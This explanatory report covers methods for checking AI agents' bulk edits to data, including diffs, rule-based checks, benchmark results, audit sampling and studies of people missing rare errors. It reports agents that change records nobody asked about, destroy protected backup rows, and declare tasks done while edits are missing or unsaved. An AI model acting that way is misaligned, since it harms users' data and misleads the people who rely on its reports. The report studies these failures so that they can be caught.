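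Correll and colleagues also warn that default settings can hide flaws. For example, common rules for choosing the number of bars in a histogram assume that the data follow a bell curve, and can smooth over unusual values if the data have a different shape. Users could adjust the chart, but they have no reason to if it looks fine.

A histogram of per-row differences is often more useful. The program subtracts each old value from the new one and counts how often each difference occurs. Suppose an agent has to add $10 to the monthly fee of 5,000 customers who pay between $20 and $900, but it adds $100 to one fee of $250. The new fee of $350 doesn't stand out among the others, and the lowest and highest fees are $30 and $910, as they should be. The histogram of differences shows 4,999 rows at $10 and one at $100. A missed customer would also stand out, at $0, if the program includes unchanged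 rows.

The chart might still not show the error. If the bar for 4,999 customers is 400 pixels tall, the bar for one customer is less than a tenth of a pixel. Printing the minimum and maximum difference next to the chart solves this. The chart is still useful because the maximum of $100 doesn't show whether one customer or 500 received the wrong increase. *Exploratory Visual Analysis for Increasing Data Readiness in Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024) similarly notes that minimum and maximum values are easier to interpret with the distribution, which helps distinguish an outlier from a recurring error.

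Raw differences work less well when the correct change varies from row to row. The following table compares the summaries for two possible mistakes in the bonus table. In one, James receives $12,100. In the other, the agent swaps Amber's and Allen's new bonuses.

| Summary | Correct table | James's error | Amber and Allen swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total of new bonuses | $162,480 | $162,580 | $162,480 |
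| Lowest and highest new bonus | $11,000 and $27,250 | same | same |
| Lowest and highest difference | $0 and $2,250 | same | −$2,210 and $4,440 |
| Largest miss from the three rules | $0 | $100 | $3,650 |

The swap doesn't change the total or the histogram of new bonuses, but it shows up in the differences. Amber's bonus fell by $2,210, although nobody's bonus should have gone down, and Allen's rose by almost twice the largest correct raise. James's extra $100 is well within the range of ordinary raises, so the minimum and maximum differences don't reveal it. To find it, the program has to compare each bonus with the formula for its group. If everyone gets the same percentage raise, it is enough to divide each new value by the old one, since every correct row gives the same ratio apart from rounding.

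### Comparing tables without matching their rows

All of these per-row methods require the program to match each new row to its old version. Many tools compare only the distributions. DataPrep's *plot_diff()*, for example, draws a histogram for each numeric column of two or more datasets. *Data Diff* (Sutton, Hobson and colleagues, 2018) describes a more elaborate system, unrelated to DataDiff. It looks for a simple set of changes, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit or reordering the columns, that would make one table look like a sample from the same population as the other.

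Sutton and colleagues had trained a model on hospital records covering about 100,000 patients a year, with 4,000 columns per patient. Each year brought the same kind of data about different people. When a new year's data arrived, a simple comparison showed that the statistics for columns 562 to 568 had changed. The hospital then found a subtle bug in the database code that had prepared the new table. In another project, the new data included 1,400 people over the age of 120.

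These were systematic errors, which distributions reveal well. One wrong record among 100,000 would hardly affect a column's statistics, and Sutton and colleagues tuned their system to ignore small differences. It penalizes complicated explanations and sets the penalty according to the false alarm rate the analyst will accept. That makes sense when comparing two different groups of patients. But after a bulk edit, the program usually has the same records with the same identifiers, so comparing only the distributions throws away the information that would expose a stray edit.

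People seem to find comparisons between versions of a dataset helpful. In *Diff in the Loop*, Wang, Epperson and colleagues (2022) gave visualized differences to 16 professional data scientists and found that these helped them understand the implications of their work, which is a much broader result than noticing one wrong row.

Some newer software matches rows and also describes what the changed rows have in common. One example is datadiffer, a table-comparison tool listed on Socket, a site with information about software packages. Its developers promote it for checking the work of AI agents. In its demonstration, about 432 orders changed and 49,318 did not. The tool matches orders by identifier, counts the changed rows in each column, shows a few old and new amounts, and reports that 98.6 percent of the modified orders came from Germany. If someone had asked an agent to update only German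 orders, the most useful part of that result would be the other 1.4 percent, about six orders that the agent should not have changed.

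## Checking every edit against a stated rule: tests for unintended changes in agent benchmarks

If someone tells an agent to update only German orders, a program can check whether any orders from other countries changed. The rule it checks comes from the instruction, whereas LSdiff and ChARLES derive their rules from the changes themselves. Researchers who build agent benchmarks use stated rules like this one to detect changes that nobody asked for.

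### How the check works

A stated rule has three parts. For the example mailbox, they could be:

- The scope is every message that is from 2025, had the label Billing before the task, and has an attachment with "invoice" in its file name.
- The label is the only field that may change.
- The new label must be Invoices.

Before the task, a program saves a copy of the mailbox. Afterwards it uses the copy and the rule to work out what each message should look like. If x is a message before the task, then

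expected(x) = x with the label Invoices, if x is in scope

expected(x) = x, if it is not

The program flags every message that differs in any way from its expected version.

| Messages | In scope | Expected label | Actual label | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,997 correct edits | yes | Invoices | Invoices | no |
| Message from 2024 (out-of-scope edit) | no | Billing | Invoices | yes |
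| Invoice labeled Internal (wrong-value edit) | yes | Invoices | Internal | yes |
| Overlooked invoice (missed edit) | yes | Invoices | Billing | yes |
| Contract named invoice.pdf (misjudged edit) | yes | Invoices | Invoices | no |
| 14,999 others | no | same as before | same as before | no |

The owner gets a list of three messages, all of them errors. The contract passes because it fits the letter of the rule.

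The program has to compare all 20,000 messages. If it checked only the 5,000 that changed, it would flag the 2024 message and the one labeled Internal but miss the overlooked invoice. Checking only some of the protected items is also risky. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) based their main measure of damage on every 50th row. They added a broader measure after finding that agents had deleted other rows without touching those. If a program protected every 50th message in the mailbox, a single stray edit would have a 2 percent chance of hitting one.

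The copy from before the task is essential because the scope depends on the old label. In the finished mailbox, only the message the agent overlooked still meets all three conditions.

### A benchmark test in detail

Some benchmarks check only that the requested result exists. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) uses tests of this kind and acknowledges that an agent would pass even if it also created a second record or changed something outside the task. In the mailbox, such a test would catch the missed and wrong-value edits but not the 2024 message.

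The same paper cites AppWorld (2024) as a benchmark that does check for unintended changes. AppWorld has 750 tasks in simulated versions of nine apps, including Gmail and Amazon. According to *ProST* (2025), a program checks the final database against conditions that people wrote by hand. Newer benchmarks do similar checks. *LegacyWorld* (2026) accepts only the intended changes to rows or fields in its patient-record tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the result of each of its 507 business cases with a correct final state, which also reveals duplicate records.

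Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, built copies of seven kinds of website, including Gmail. In one task, which is very close to the mailbox example, the agent must mark all five unread invoice emails as read. The scoring program compares the server's data before and after the task and lists every record the agent created, changed or deleted. It then applies two kinds of requirement. Obligations are changes the agent must make, here one for each of the five emails. Invariants protect data that must stay the same, here every other message.

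The program pairs each obligation with a different change, so a duplicate can't stand in for a missing item. The score is

score = share of obligations met − penalties for broken invariants

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. An agent that marks four of the five emails scores 0.8. One that marks all five and an unrelated message meets every obligation but incurs a penalty. Both fail, because passing requires a score of 1 with no penalty. An agent that does nothing scores 0, since it gets no credit for leaving other messages alone.

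The stated rule in the mailbox example covers 5,000 messages. The agent followed it for 4,998 of them, or 99.96 percent, but would still fail.

The agent's own report doesn't affect the result. Yin and colleagues ran every task on a normal site and on an altered one. Some altered sites sent the agent a success message when the server had saved nothing. When the six main agents declared a run on an altered site finished, it had failed 54 to 85 percent of the time, depending on the agent. Failures should be rarer on ordinary sites, but a connector that drops one update would cause the same kind of missed edit, and comparing the data would reveal it.

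### How often agents made unintended changes

*WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 690 office tasks using five small databases, one of which held 200 customers. Some tasks were small bulk edits, such as reassigning all of one employee's sales leads who were interested in training. The study recorded a "side effect" whenever an agent changed the databases and the result didn't exactly match the correct one. The best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 43 percent of tasks and caused side effects in 26 percent.

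Two years later, *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 models on a corrected version of the benchmark. Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7 percent of tasks and caused side effects in 1.9 percent.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents SABench, a set of 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks, each with a list of permitted changes. In one task, the user asks the agent to answer a client's complaint. Four of the eleven models tested sent the reply but also left an unrequested comment on a linked support ticket.

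The table compares the three benchmarks. For the altered websites, it shows the share of runs in which an agent made every required change but also broke an invariant. This share is calculated from the failure counts that Yin and colleagues report.

| Benchmark | Model | Runs with an unintended change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WorkBench, 2024 | GPT-4 | 26% |
| WorkBench, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (lowest of 24) | 1.9% |
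| WorkBench, 2026 | Mistral Small 4 (highest of 24) | 44.3% |
| SABench, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (lowest of 11) | 5.5% |
| SABench, 2026 | average of 11 models | 15.2% |
| Altered websites, 2026 | average of six agents | 10.6% |

These percentages measure different things. WorkBench's side effects include half-finished work, such as canceling only some of the meetings the user wanted canceled. In 2024, more than a third of GPT-4's side effects came from website-analytics tasks, where it often drew a chart for the wrong dates. The figure for altered websites excludes runs in which an agent both made an extra change and missed a required one, so the full rate of extra changes is probably higher.

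Much of SABench's 15.2 percent rate of unauthorized changes comes from ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when two emails match. The agent was supposed to ask which one, but in 38.8 percent of these runs it made a change first. On the remaining tasks, 8.4 percent of runs included an unauthorized change, as did 4.1 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Telling agents to stop and ask before risky changes cut the overall rate by 52 to 71 percent in three models, but those models also completed fewer tasks.

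The improvement on WorkBench is real but hard to measure exactly. Correcting the benchmark raised GPT-4's completion rate by eight points, and newer models may have seen the tasks in training, which have been public since 2024. Neither seems enough to explain the rise from 43 to 97.7 percent.

Like the document-editing benchmarks, these tests give no error rate per record, but they show one way edits get missed. WorkBench's calendar search returns at most five events. When asked to cancel all future meetings with someone, the GPT-4 agent sometimes canceled only those found in one search. Styles and Miller still saw models treat such incomplete results as complete in 2026. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) describes models that were given a list of 12 emails or 8 sales leads, handled some of them correctly, and then reported that they were done.

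### What the user has to decide

A benchmark's designers know the correct final state because they create it along with the task, but a user has only an instruction, and even a clear one leaves questions. In the mailbox, "2025" could refer to the date a message arrived or the date on the invoice, and a receipt might or might not count as an invoice. The owner also hasn't said whether the agent may mark messages as read when it opens them.

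Specialists make mistakes with such rules too. Styles and Miller corrected the answer or the wording in 56 of WorkBench's 690 tasks, or 8 percent. In some, the program that calculated the expected answer started "the last N days" one day too early. In others, the instruction read "more than" while the answer was for "less than". In a bulk edit, a rule that starts a day early could flag a whole day's messages that the agent had correctly left alone.

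People may also disagree about what an instruction permits. Three volunteers judged 106 changes from SABench without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. There was no majority for yes or no on 28 of them, and the majority agreed with the benchmark on 72 of the other 78. The disputed share might be smaller in everyday work, since the sample deliberately covered every kind of difficult task.

Sometimes the literal rule is clear but wrong. Kaya and colleagues told small open models that an application used only five named tables and that they should "remove anything else". The database also contained a backup copy of the orders, which wasn't on the list, but the researchers had separately marked rows in it as protected. On three of the database systems, the agent destroyed protected rows in 81 to 83 percent of trials. A check based on the instruction would have approved the loss of the backup, but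 the separate marking allowed the researchers to detect it.

A standing rule could do the same for a mailbox, but the owner would have to think of it in advance. If the rule were that messages from the company's lawyers must never change, the check would flag the contract, assuming the lawyers had sent it.

### Who should write the rule

The user knows best what the instruction means but may be unable to write a test for it, because writing one is much like programming, as Miller and Marshall observed of search patterns. A language model can write the test and describe it in plain words for the user to approve. The description "2025 messages labeled Billing with 'invoice' in an attachment's file name" takes seconds to read, and it might remind the user that some contracts have misleading file names.

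If the agent that makes the edits also writes the rule, it will probably repeat any misreading of the instruction in the rule. In an example from Styles and Miller, a user asked for a meeting with Dmitri if he had any overdue tasks. Dmitri had two unfinished tasks due that day and none past due, but the model treated the two as overdue and booked the meeting. If the same model had to reassign every overdue task in a company and wrote a rule covering tasks "due today or earlier", it would wrongly reassign all the tasks due that day, and those edits would all pass the check.

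Such a rule can still catch slips in carrying out the task. If the agent understands the mailbox instruction but leaves one identifier off a list, checking the edits against its own rule will reveal the missed one. The agent should write the rule before making any changes, because a rule written afterwards could describe the mistakes as intended, much as ChARLES can report one wrong bonus as company policy.

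A third option is a separate model that sees the instruction but not the edits. In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to draft tasks and the conditions for checking them. Human reviewers then made sure the tasks were possible and adjusted their wording. The benchmark used these conditions to test other models.

Two models can still misread an instruction in the same way. But if one model's rule looks for "invoice" in the file name and the other's looks for an amount due inside the attachment, the rules will probably give different results for the contract. The owner could then check only the messages on which the results differ, and might catch the misjudged edit. None of the benchmarks described here tested this.

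The checking program can also have errors. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark that reset its database to run the reference solution and did not restore the agent's version. A program that later scored the run therefore read the reference solution's data and could pass an agent that had failed. With the same bug, a mailbox check would flag nothing, whatever the agent had done. To catch such errors, Kaya and colleagues planted known damage in every database system before their study and confirmed that their scoring program detected it. Software for ordinary users could change one message in a test copy and confirm that the checking program flags it.

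### When legitimate changes flood the list

A reviewer can easily check three flags, but a strict rule can produce thousands. If the agent marked all 5,000 messages as read while opening their attachments, the program would flag every message, because only the label was supposed to change. The three real errors would be hard to find among the 5,000 flags.

One of Kaya and colleagues' measures had a similar problem. It counted nearly any command that deleted or updated data as attempted damage, even if the user had asked for the change. It flagged 90 percent of trials where the task was to delete certain records and about 70 percent of trials where the task was to update them.

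Benchmarks avoid some false alarms by exempting certain changes. Agent-Diff ignores listed fields, such as the time a record was last modified, and fails the agent for any other change that its conditions don't cover. SABench uses a narrower exemption. An agent may mark a message as read only if it also does something else with that message, such as replying to it or moving it. If the check ignored read status completely, it would miss messages that the agent marked as read by mistake.

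Broader exemptions hide more errors. When *Task Success Is Not Enough* exempted any extra change to an item the agent was allowed to edit, SABench's rate fell from 15.2 to 13.3 percent. Counting only changes visible to outsiders lowered it to 7.6 percent. In the mailbox example, the first exemption could cover the message labeled Internal, and the second would cover every unintended edit, because outsiders can't see the labels.

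The list can also fill up with other people's edits. Benchmarks run each agent in a separate copy of the data, so every change comes from the agent. In a shared customer table, a colleague's correction made during the task would look like an out-of-scope edit by the agent. The program could tell their edits apart by comparing the changes with a log of the agent's requests. It could also list new records separately, since they have no earlier version.

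The remaining flags may be exceptions that the owner forgot to mention. Suppose 300 of the unchanged messages are disputed invoices that should stay in Billing. They meet the rule's conditions, so the program flags them as missed edits and the list grows from 3 messages to 303. If they all carry a note about the dispute, the program can show them as one group. The owner can then add the exception to the rule and run the check again, which leaves the three real errors. The owner has to approve such exceptions, because an agent that could add them freely could also exempt the message from 2024.

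## Inspecting a sample of the changed rows: what audit sampling can and cannot find

A check against the stated rule can't catch the contract named invoice.pdf, and nobody will open 5,000 attachments to find it, so reviewers usually open only some of them. Auditors have worked this way for decades, and their rules describe which conclusions a sample can and can't support.

### What auditors use a sample for

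In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for auditing listed companies. Its *AS 2315* defines audit sampling as checking fewer than all the items in a set to evaluate some characteristic of the whole set. That characteristic is usually a rate or a sum of money. To test whether a company approves its payments properly, an auditor first decides what share of unapproved payments would be tolerable, then uses a sample to help judge whether the true share is higher.

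In one of the standard's examples, the tolerable rate is 5 percent and the auditor finds no errors in 60 items. The auditor may then conclude that the risk that the true rate is above 5 percent is acceptably low. If 5 percent of the items were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain no errors only 4.6 percent of the time. In the example mailbox, 5 percent of the changed messages is 250, so the same result would give the owner good reason to think that no more than about 250 labels are wrong.

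Auditors also project errors from a sample to the whole. If an auditor checks every twentieth item in a set of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000, the projected overstatement is $60,000. The auditor can use that figure without knowing which of the other 950 items are wrong, but the mailbox owner needs to find the particular message.

If the savings from sampling don't justify the uncertainty, the PCAOB says "the only alternative is to examine all of the data".

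### The chance of drawing a stray edit

Suppose an agent changes N rows and gets k of them wrong, and a person opens n of the changed rows at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one wrong row is

P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that avoid every wrong row. When only one row is wrong, the formula reduces to n/N.

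The table applies the formula to the three stray edits among the mailbox's 5,000 changed messages and to a systematic error that affects 10 percent of those messages.

| Messages opened | Chance of including a given stray edit | Chance of including at least one of the three | Chance of revealing an error in 500 messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 88% |
| 100 | 2% | 5.9% | over 99.9% |
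| 1,000 | 20% | 48.8% | over 99.9% |
| 4,750 | 95% | over 99.9% | 100% |

An owner who opens 100 messages has a 98 percent chance of missing the contract. To have a 95 percent chance of finding it, the owner would have to open 4,750, which is almost as much work as opening them all. But opening only 20 will usually reveal the systematic error.

According to the PCAOB, the number of items in a set has "virtually no effect" on how many an auditor needs to sample, unless the set is very small. If 60 sampled items are all clean, the evidence against a 5 percent error rate is about as strong for a set of 5,000 as for one of 500,000. Set size does matter when the auditor is looking for one stray edit. A sample of 100 has a 2 percent chance of including that edit among 5,000 changes and a 0.02 percent chance among 500,000.

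Sampling is most useful for finding common misjudged edits. If 300 of the 5,000 relabeled messages held contracts named invoice.pdf, a sample of 50 would include at least one about 95 percent of the time. A program could then search for the others. The PCAOB similarly asks auditors to consider the number of errors and the cause of each, such as carelessness or a misunderstood instruction.

All these figures assume that the person recognizes every error in the rows they open. The PCAOB classifies failing to recognize an error as "nonsampling risk", which would remain even if the auditor examined every item.

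### What a clean sample shows

If the owner opens 100 random messages and finds nothing wrong, the error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. This follows from the "rule of three". If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit on its probability is 3/n at 95 percent confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

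The rule comes from the probability that a random sample contains no errors. If a share p of the rows is wrong, that probability is about (1 − p)ⁿ for a sample of n rows. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, trace the rule to a standard exact method for calculating such limits.

For the mailbox, 3 percent is 150 messages. An exact calculation gives about 146, because the owner has already checked 100 of the 5,000 and found no errors. To rule out as few as five wrong messages with the same confidence, the owner would have to open about 2,250 and find them all correct.

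The upper limit does not estimate how many messages are wrong. The changed messages contain only three stray edits, and a sample of 100 would miss all three 94 percent of the time. The sample would always be clean if there were no stray edits, so a clean result barely distinguishes the two cases. Suppose that one in twenty bulk edits of this size contains a single stray edit and the rest contain none. After 100 clean rows, the chance that this bulk edit contains a stray edit falls from 5 percent to 4.9 percent.

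### Sampling what the agent left alone

A sample of the changed messages can't include the overlooked invoice. Similarly, the PCAOB points out that an auditor can't find unrecorded transactions by sampling the recorded ones. To look for unrecorded sales, for example, the auditor can start from shipping documents and check whether each shipment appears in the accounts. To look for the invoice, the mailbox owner would have to sample the 15,000 messages that the agent left alone.

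Lawyers use sampling to check their searches of large email collections. In US lawsuits, each side has to give relevant documents to the other, and it often finds them with search terms or classification software. The documents that the search leaves behind, or that reviewers reject, are called the null set. In an elusion test, lawyers check a random sample of the null set for relevant documents that the process missed.

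In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), the two sides disagreed about whether to sample the null set, the documents that the search terms didn't match. The plaintiffs wanted a random sample. The defendants proposed discussing more search terms only if the other side reasonably believed that certain categories of documents were missing, so someone would have to suspect a gap before anyone looked for it. An owner who checks for missed edits only when an invoice seems to be missing is in much the same position.

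A 2023 order in the patent case *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* shows how much an elusion test can miss. Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in its null set and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08 percent. Favro, whom the court had appointed to resolve discovery disputes, applied this rate to a later null set of 662,502 documents and estimated that about 530 relevant documents remained. The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only two hits, and its 95 percent confidence interval is about 70 to 2,000 documents.

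Deal Genius then ran one more search, proposed by the other side, which returned 28 documents. All were relevant, and none had been in the sample. Favro thought this cast doubt on the test's reliability, partly because the null set contained so many irrelevant emails. But even a perfectly conducted sample of that size would have had only about an 11 percent chance of including any of the 28. The targeted search found them because it looked for particular words and names.

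The mailbox owner can also narrow the search. A random sample of 100 of the 15,000 unchanged messages has a 0.7 percent chance of including the overlooked invoice. If the owner samples 100 of only the 3,000 messages still labeled Billing, the chance rises to 3.3 percent. If 200 of those 3,000 are from 2025 and have an attachment, the owner could open them all. This search is deliberately broader than the stated rule, so it could also find an invoice named scan0042.pdf, which a rule based on file names would miss.

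Sampling both the accepted and the rejected documents shows more than sampling only one group. Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, ordered this for reviews that used classification software. The sample had 500 documents that the review had accepted as relevant, 500 that human reviewers had rejected and 2,000 that the software had excluded without human review. A lawyer familiar with the case then judged all 3,000 in a single mixed set, without knowing which group each came from or what the first review had decided.

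The results give an estimate of recall, the share of relevant documents that the review found:

recall ≈ found / (found + wrongly rejected + wrongly excluded)

Each number on the right is the size of a pile multiplied by the share of relevant documents in its sample. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, also recommends sampling all three piles because sampling only the null set can make recall look too high.

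Gilbert considered a recall of 70 to 80 percent consistent with an adequate review, although the importance of the missed documents also mattered. At 80 percent recall, an agent that correctly moved 5,000 invoices would have missed another 1,250. The method is also too imprecise to count a few missed edits. If the agent had overlooked one invoice, a sample of 2,000 unchanged messages would include it 13 percent of the time, giving an estimate of 7.5 missed invoices, and the estimate would be zero the rest of the time.

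The blind review is worth copying, even for a small sample. A program could mix changed and unchanged messages, hide their labels and ask the owner to label each one. This would prevent the owner from automatically agreeing with the agent, though choosing a label takes more effort than approving one.

### Choosing rows that are more likely to be wrong

A person who can open only 100 rows doesn't have to choose them all at random. Auditors can divide items into similar groups and sample each group separately. They can also individually examine items that are too risky to leave to chance.

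A program can group the changed messages by old label, new label and year, which gives one group of 4,998 messages and two groups of one. The owner can then open both single messages and 98 from the large group. This sample always includes the message labeled Internal and the message from 2024, whereas a simple random sample of 100 would include both only about once in 2,500 tries. The contract is in the large group, so the chance of finding it stays at about 2 percent.

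Opening one row from every group catches an error that affects a whole group. If an agent assigns all three customers in Malta to the wrong salesperson, any one of their rows will show it. But if only one of the three is wrong, opening a single row has a one-in-three chance of finding it. Opening every row in a small group is safer and takes little extra work.

Extreme values are also worth checking early. In the earlier example of 5,000 monthly fees, sorting by the size of the increase puts the customer who received $100 instead of $10 at the top. Auditors also consider the possible cost of an error, and individually examine any item that could distort the accounts by itself. They can give larger items a higher chance of selection, so that a $50,000 invoice is ten times as likely to enter the sample as a $5,000 one. A mailbox owner might start with messages from the company's lawyers, which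 could reveal the contract.

The error rate in a targeted sample doesn't apply to the whole set. In the sample of 100 that includes both singletons, at least two messages are wrong. Projecting that 2 percent onto all 5,000 would suggest 100 errors. Auditors avoid this by projecting each group separately and adding the results. If the 98 messages from the large group are clean, the estimate is just the two known errors, although up to about 3 percent of the large group could still be wrong.

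### Why the agent shouldn't choose the sample

If an agent reports that it checked 100 messages and found them all correct, the probabilities above apply only if it drew those messages at random. The PCAOB requires that every item have an opportunity to enter the sample. Without meaning to mislead, an agent might show the first 100 messages it changed, which gives a stray edit later in the list no chance of appearing. It might also pick clear examples of invoices, which tends to leave out the unusual messages where mistakes are more likely.

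An ordinary program can draw the rows at random. It should do so after the agent has finished, so that the agent can't take extra care with the rows someone will inspect. The owner should judge the sample, because an agent that mistook a contract for an invoice may make the same mistake again when it checks its work. The agent can also supply a separate list of edits it was unsure about. That list may be well worth reading, but it gives no guarantee about the other edits.

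### Example rows that explain a change

Sample rows can also help people understand what a bulk edit did. *Smallset Timelines* (Lucchesi, Kuhnert and colleagues, 2022) presents software that illustrates how someone prepared a dataset for analysis. The software shows a few rows, usually 5 to 15, at successive stages, with colors for additions, edits and deletions. It offers automatic selection because people who pick the rows by hand can choose misleading examples.

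They compared three automatic methods on a table of 100 rows that went through three steps. The first step deleted some rows, the second filled in missing values and removed a column, and the third added a column. A random selection of five rows included none that the first step had changed. The second method, coverage, requires at least one example of every step:

Σ zᵢcᵢₕ > 0 for every step h

Here zᵢ is 1 if the program selects row i, and cᵢₕ is 1 if step h changed that row. The selected rows met this requirement, but four of the five had gone through the same steps. The third method adds variety by choosing rows whose changes differ in as many columns as possible. It selected a more informative set, including one row that had changed very little.

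Coverage would be useful when an agent carries out several instructions at once. If it relabels 5,000 invoices and forwards two complaints, the selection will include at least one of the forwarded messages. But the software records only whether a cell was edited, added, deleted or unchanged. Changing a label to Invoices and changing it to Internal would both count as edits, so the software couldn't distinguish the edit with the wrong value from the correct ones without also comparing the new values.

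The variety method compares every pair of rows, which is another problem for large tables. In an example with 11,008 home-loan records, Lucchesi (2024), in *Visualisation and Software to Communicate Data Preprocessing Decisions*, first drew a random 5 percent of the rows and then had the software choose seven of those. A single unusual row would have had a 95 percent chance of being left out of the random draw, so the software would never have compared it with the others.

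Lucchesi also held four focus groups with 13 people who work with data. Some wanted to know how the software had chosen the rows, and worried that someone could select rows that gave an incomplete account of the changes. Others asked whether the rows were representative, which they are not meant to be. Several liked seeing the changes rather than trusting a description, and some thought the tool could help them find problems in their own work.

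The participants' feedback may have been generous, because Lucchesi had recruited them through professional contacts and led the discussions, and most had only watched a demonstration. The study did not test whether the examples helped anyone find an error. One participant said that seeing such a figure in a paper would "increase my confidence that they knew what they were doing." That confidence could be misplaced for a bulk edit of 5,000 rows, since even a random sample of 15 rows would have only a 0.3 percent chance of including a given unintended edit.

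## Reading every changed row: experiments with people and with language models

Someone who reads all 5,000 changes in the example mailbox will have the three stray edits in front of them, whereas a sample could leave them out. The overlooked invoice can't appear in a list of changes. The reader still has to notice the stray edits, and psychologists have measured how often people overlook things that are visible but rare.

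### People miss more targets when targets are rare

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Fleck and Mitroff report these figures in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), for which they repeated the experiment with a change.

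Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among 3 to 18 gray objects, such as toys and birds, and to press one key for "present" and another for "absent". Each person did 1,400 searches in blocks where 50, 10 or 2 percent of the displays contained a tool. The ten people who had only those two keys missed 10, 19 and 31 percent of the tools as tools became rarer. The other ten, who had an extra key for correcting their previous answer, missed 4, 10 and 10 percent. People had evidently seen many of the tools but pressed "absent" too quickly, out of habit.

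A correction key doesn't always help. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites research in which the key did not reduce the extra misses in harder searches.

Professionals show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed at about 1 percent of cases. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12 percent. Seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work were found by all six readers. The comparison is imperfect because the later session was obviously a test.

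Stray edits can be much rarer than 1 percent. The three in the mailbox make up 0.06 percent of the changed messages. Mitroff and Biggs studied such low rates in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, using data from a game in which players look for illegal items. Players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rare items differed from the common ones, so some of the gap may come from how easy each was to recognize.

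| Searchers | Missed when common | Missed when rare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People searching baggage-like pictures, 2005 | 7% (in 50% of pictures) | 30% (in 1%) |
| Young adults looking for tools | 10% (in 50% of displays) | 31% (in 2%) |
| Young adults who could correct their last answer | 4% (in 50% of displays) | 10% (in 2%) |
| Radiologists | 12% (in 50% of cases) | 30% (in about 1%) |
| Game players | 8% (above 1%) | 73% (below 0.15%) |

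The evidence for the effect is strong overall. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they would answer "present", a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other items barely changed. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because its task was easy.

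The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies reported larger effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The shift was also larger in experiments that told people after every search whether they were right. A person reading a change list gets no such feedback, so their shift should be a little smaller. But Fleck and Mitroff's participants got no feedback either, and they still missed 31 percent of the rare tools.

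### People find about 60 percent of the errors in spreadsheets

Spreadsheet experiments are closer in content to a list of record changes. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and had 60 students inspect it, first alone and then in groups of three. Students found 63 percent of the errors alone and 83 percent in groups, and they were overconfident when working alone. The groups only pooled the errors their members had already found, and one group left out an error that a member had found.

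If the students had missed errors independently, three people who each miss 37 percent would all miss the same error 5 percent of the time (0.37³), and a group would have found 95 percent. The groups actually found fewer, which suggests that some errors were hard for nearly everyone, so adding readers helps less than it would if misses were independent.

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that people found 60 percent of spreadsheet errors on average across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. In one experiment, experienced developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 60 percent caught even the simplest, fewer than 10 percent caught the three hardest, and nobody found all 14. In another, people with more spreadsheet experience worked faster but found no more errors. Panko adds that people are especially bad at noticing omissions, which are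 the spreadsheet equivalent of missed edits.

Planting errors doesn't seem to distort these rates much. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), inspectors checked spreadsheets with mistakes that people had made naturally, without being told whether there were any. They found 54 of the 97 mistakes, or 56 percent.

### How similar these tasks are to reading a change list

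The picture searches resemble reviewing a list of changes in their pace and repetition. Fleck and Mitroff's participants averaged less than three seconds per display, about the pace needed to review 5,000 rows in four hours. Nearly every answer in the searches is the same, as it is when people confirm replacements one at a time in a text editor.

Some stray edits are easier to spot than others. The word "Internal" in a column of 4,999 entries reading "Invoices" is much easier to see than a tool among jumbled objects, and sorting the column would put it at one end. The message from 2024 is nearly as easy to spot if the list shows dates and the reader thinks to check them. But people in the search experiments knew what they were looking for, while someone reading a change list may not know which column has the error.

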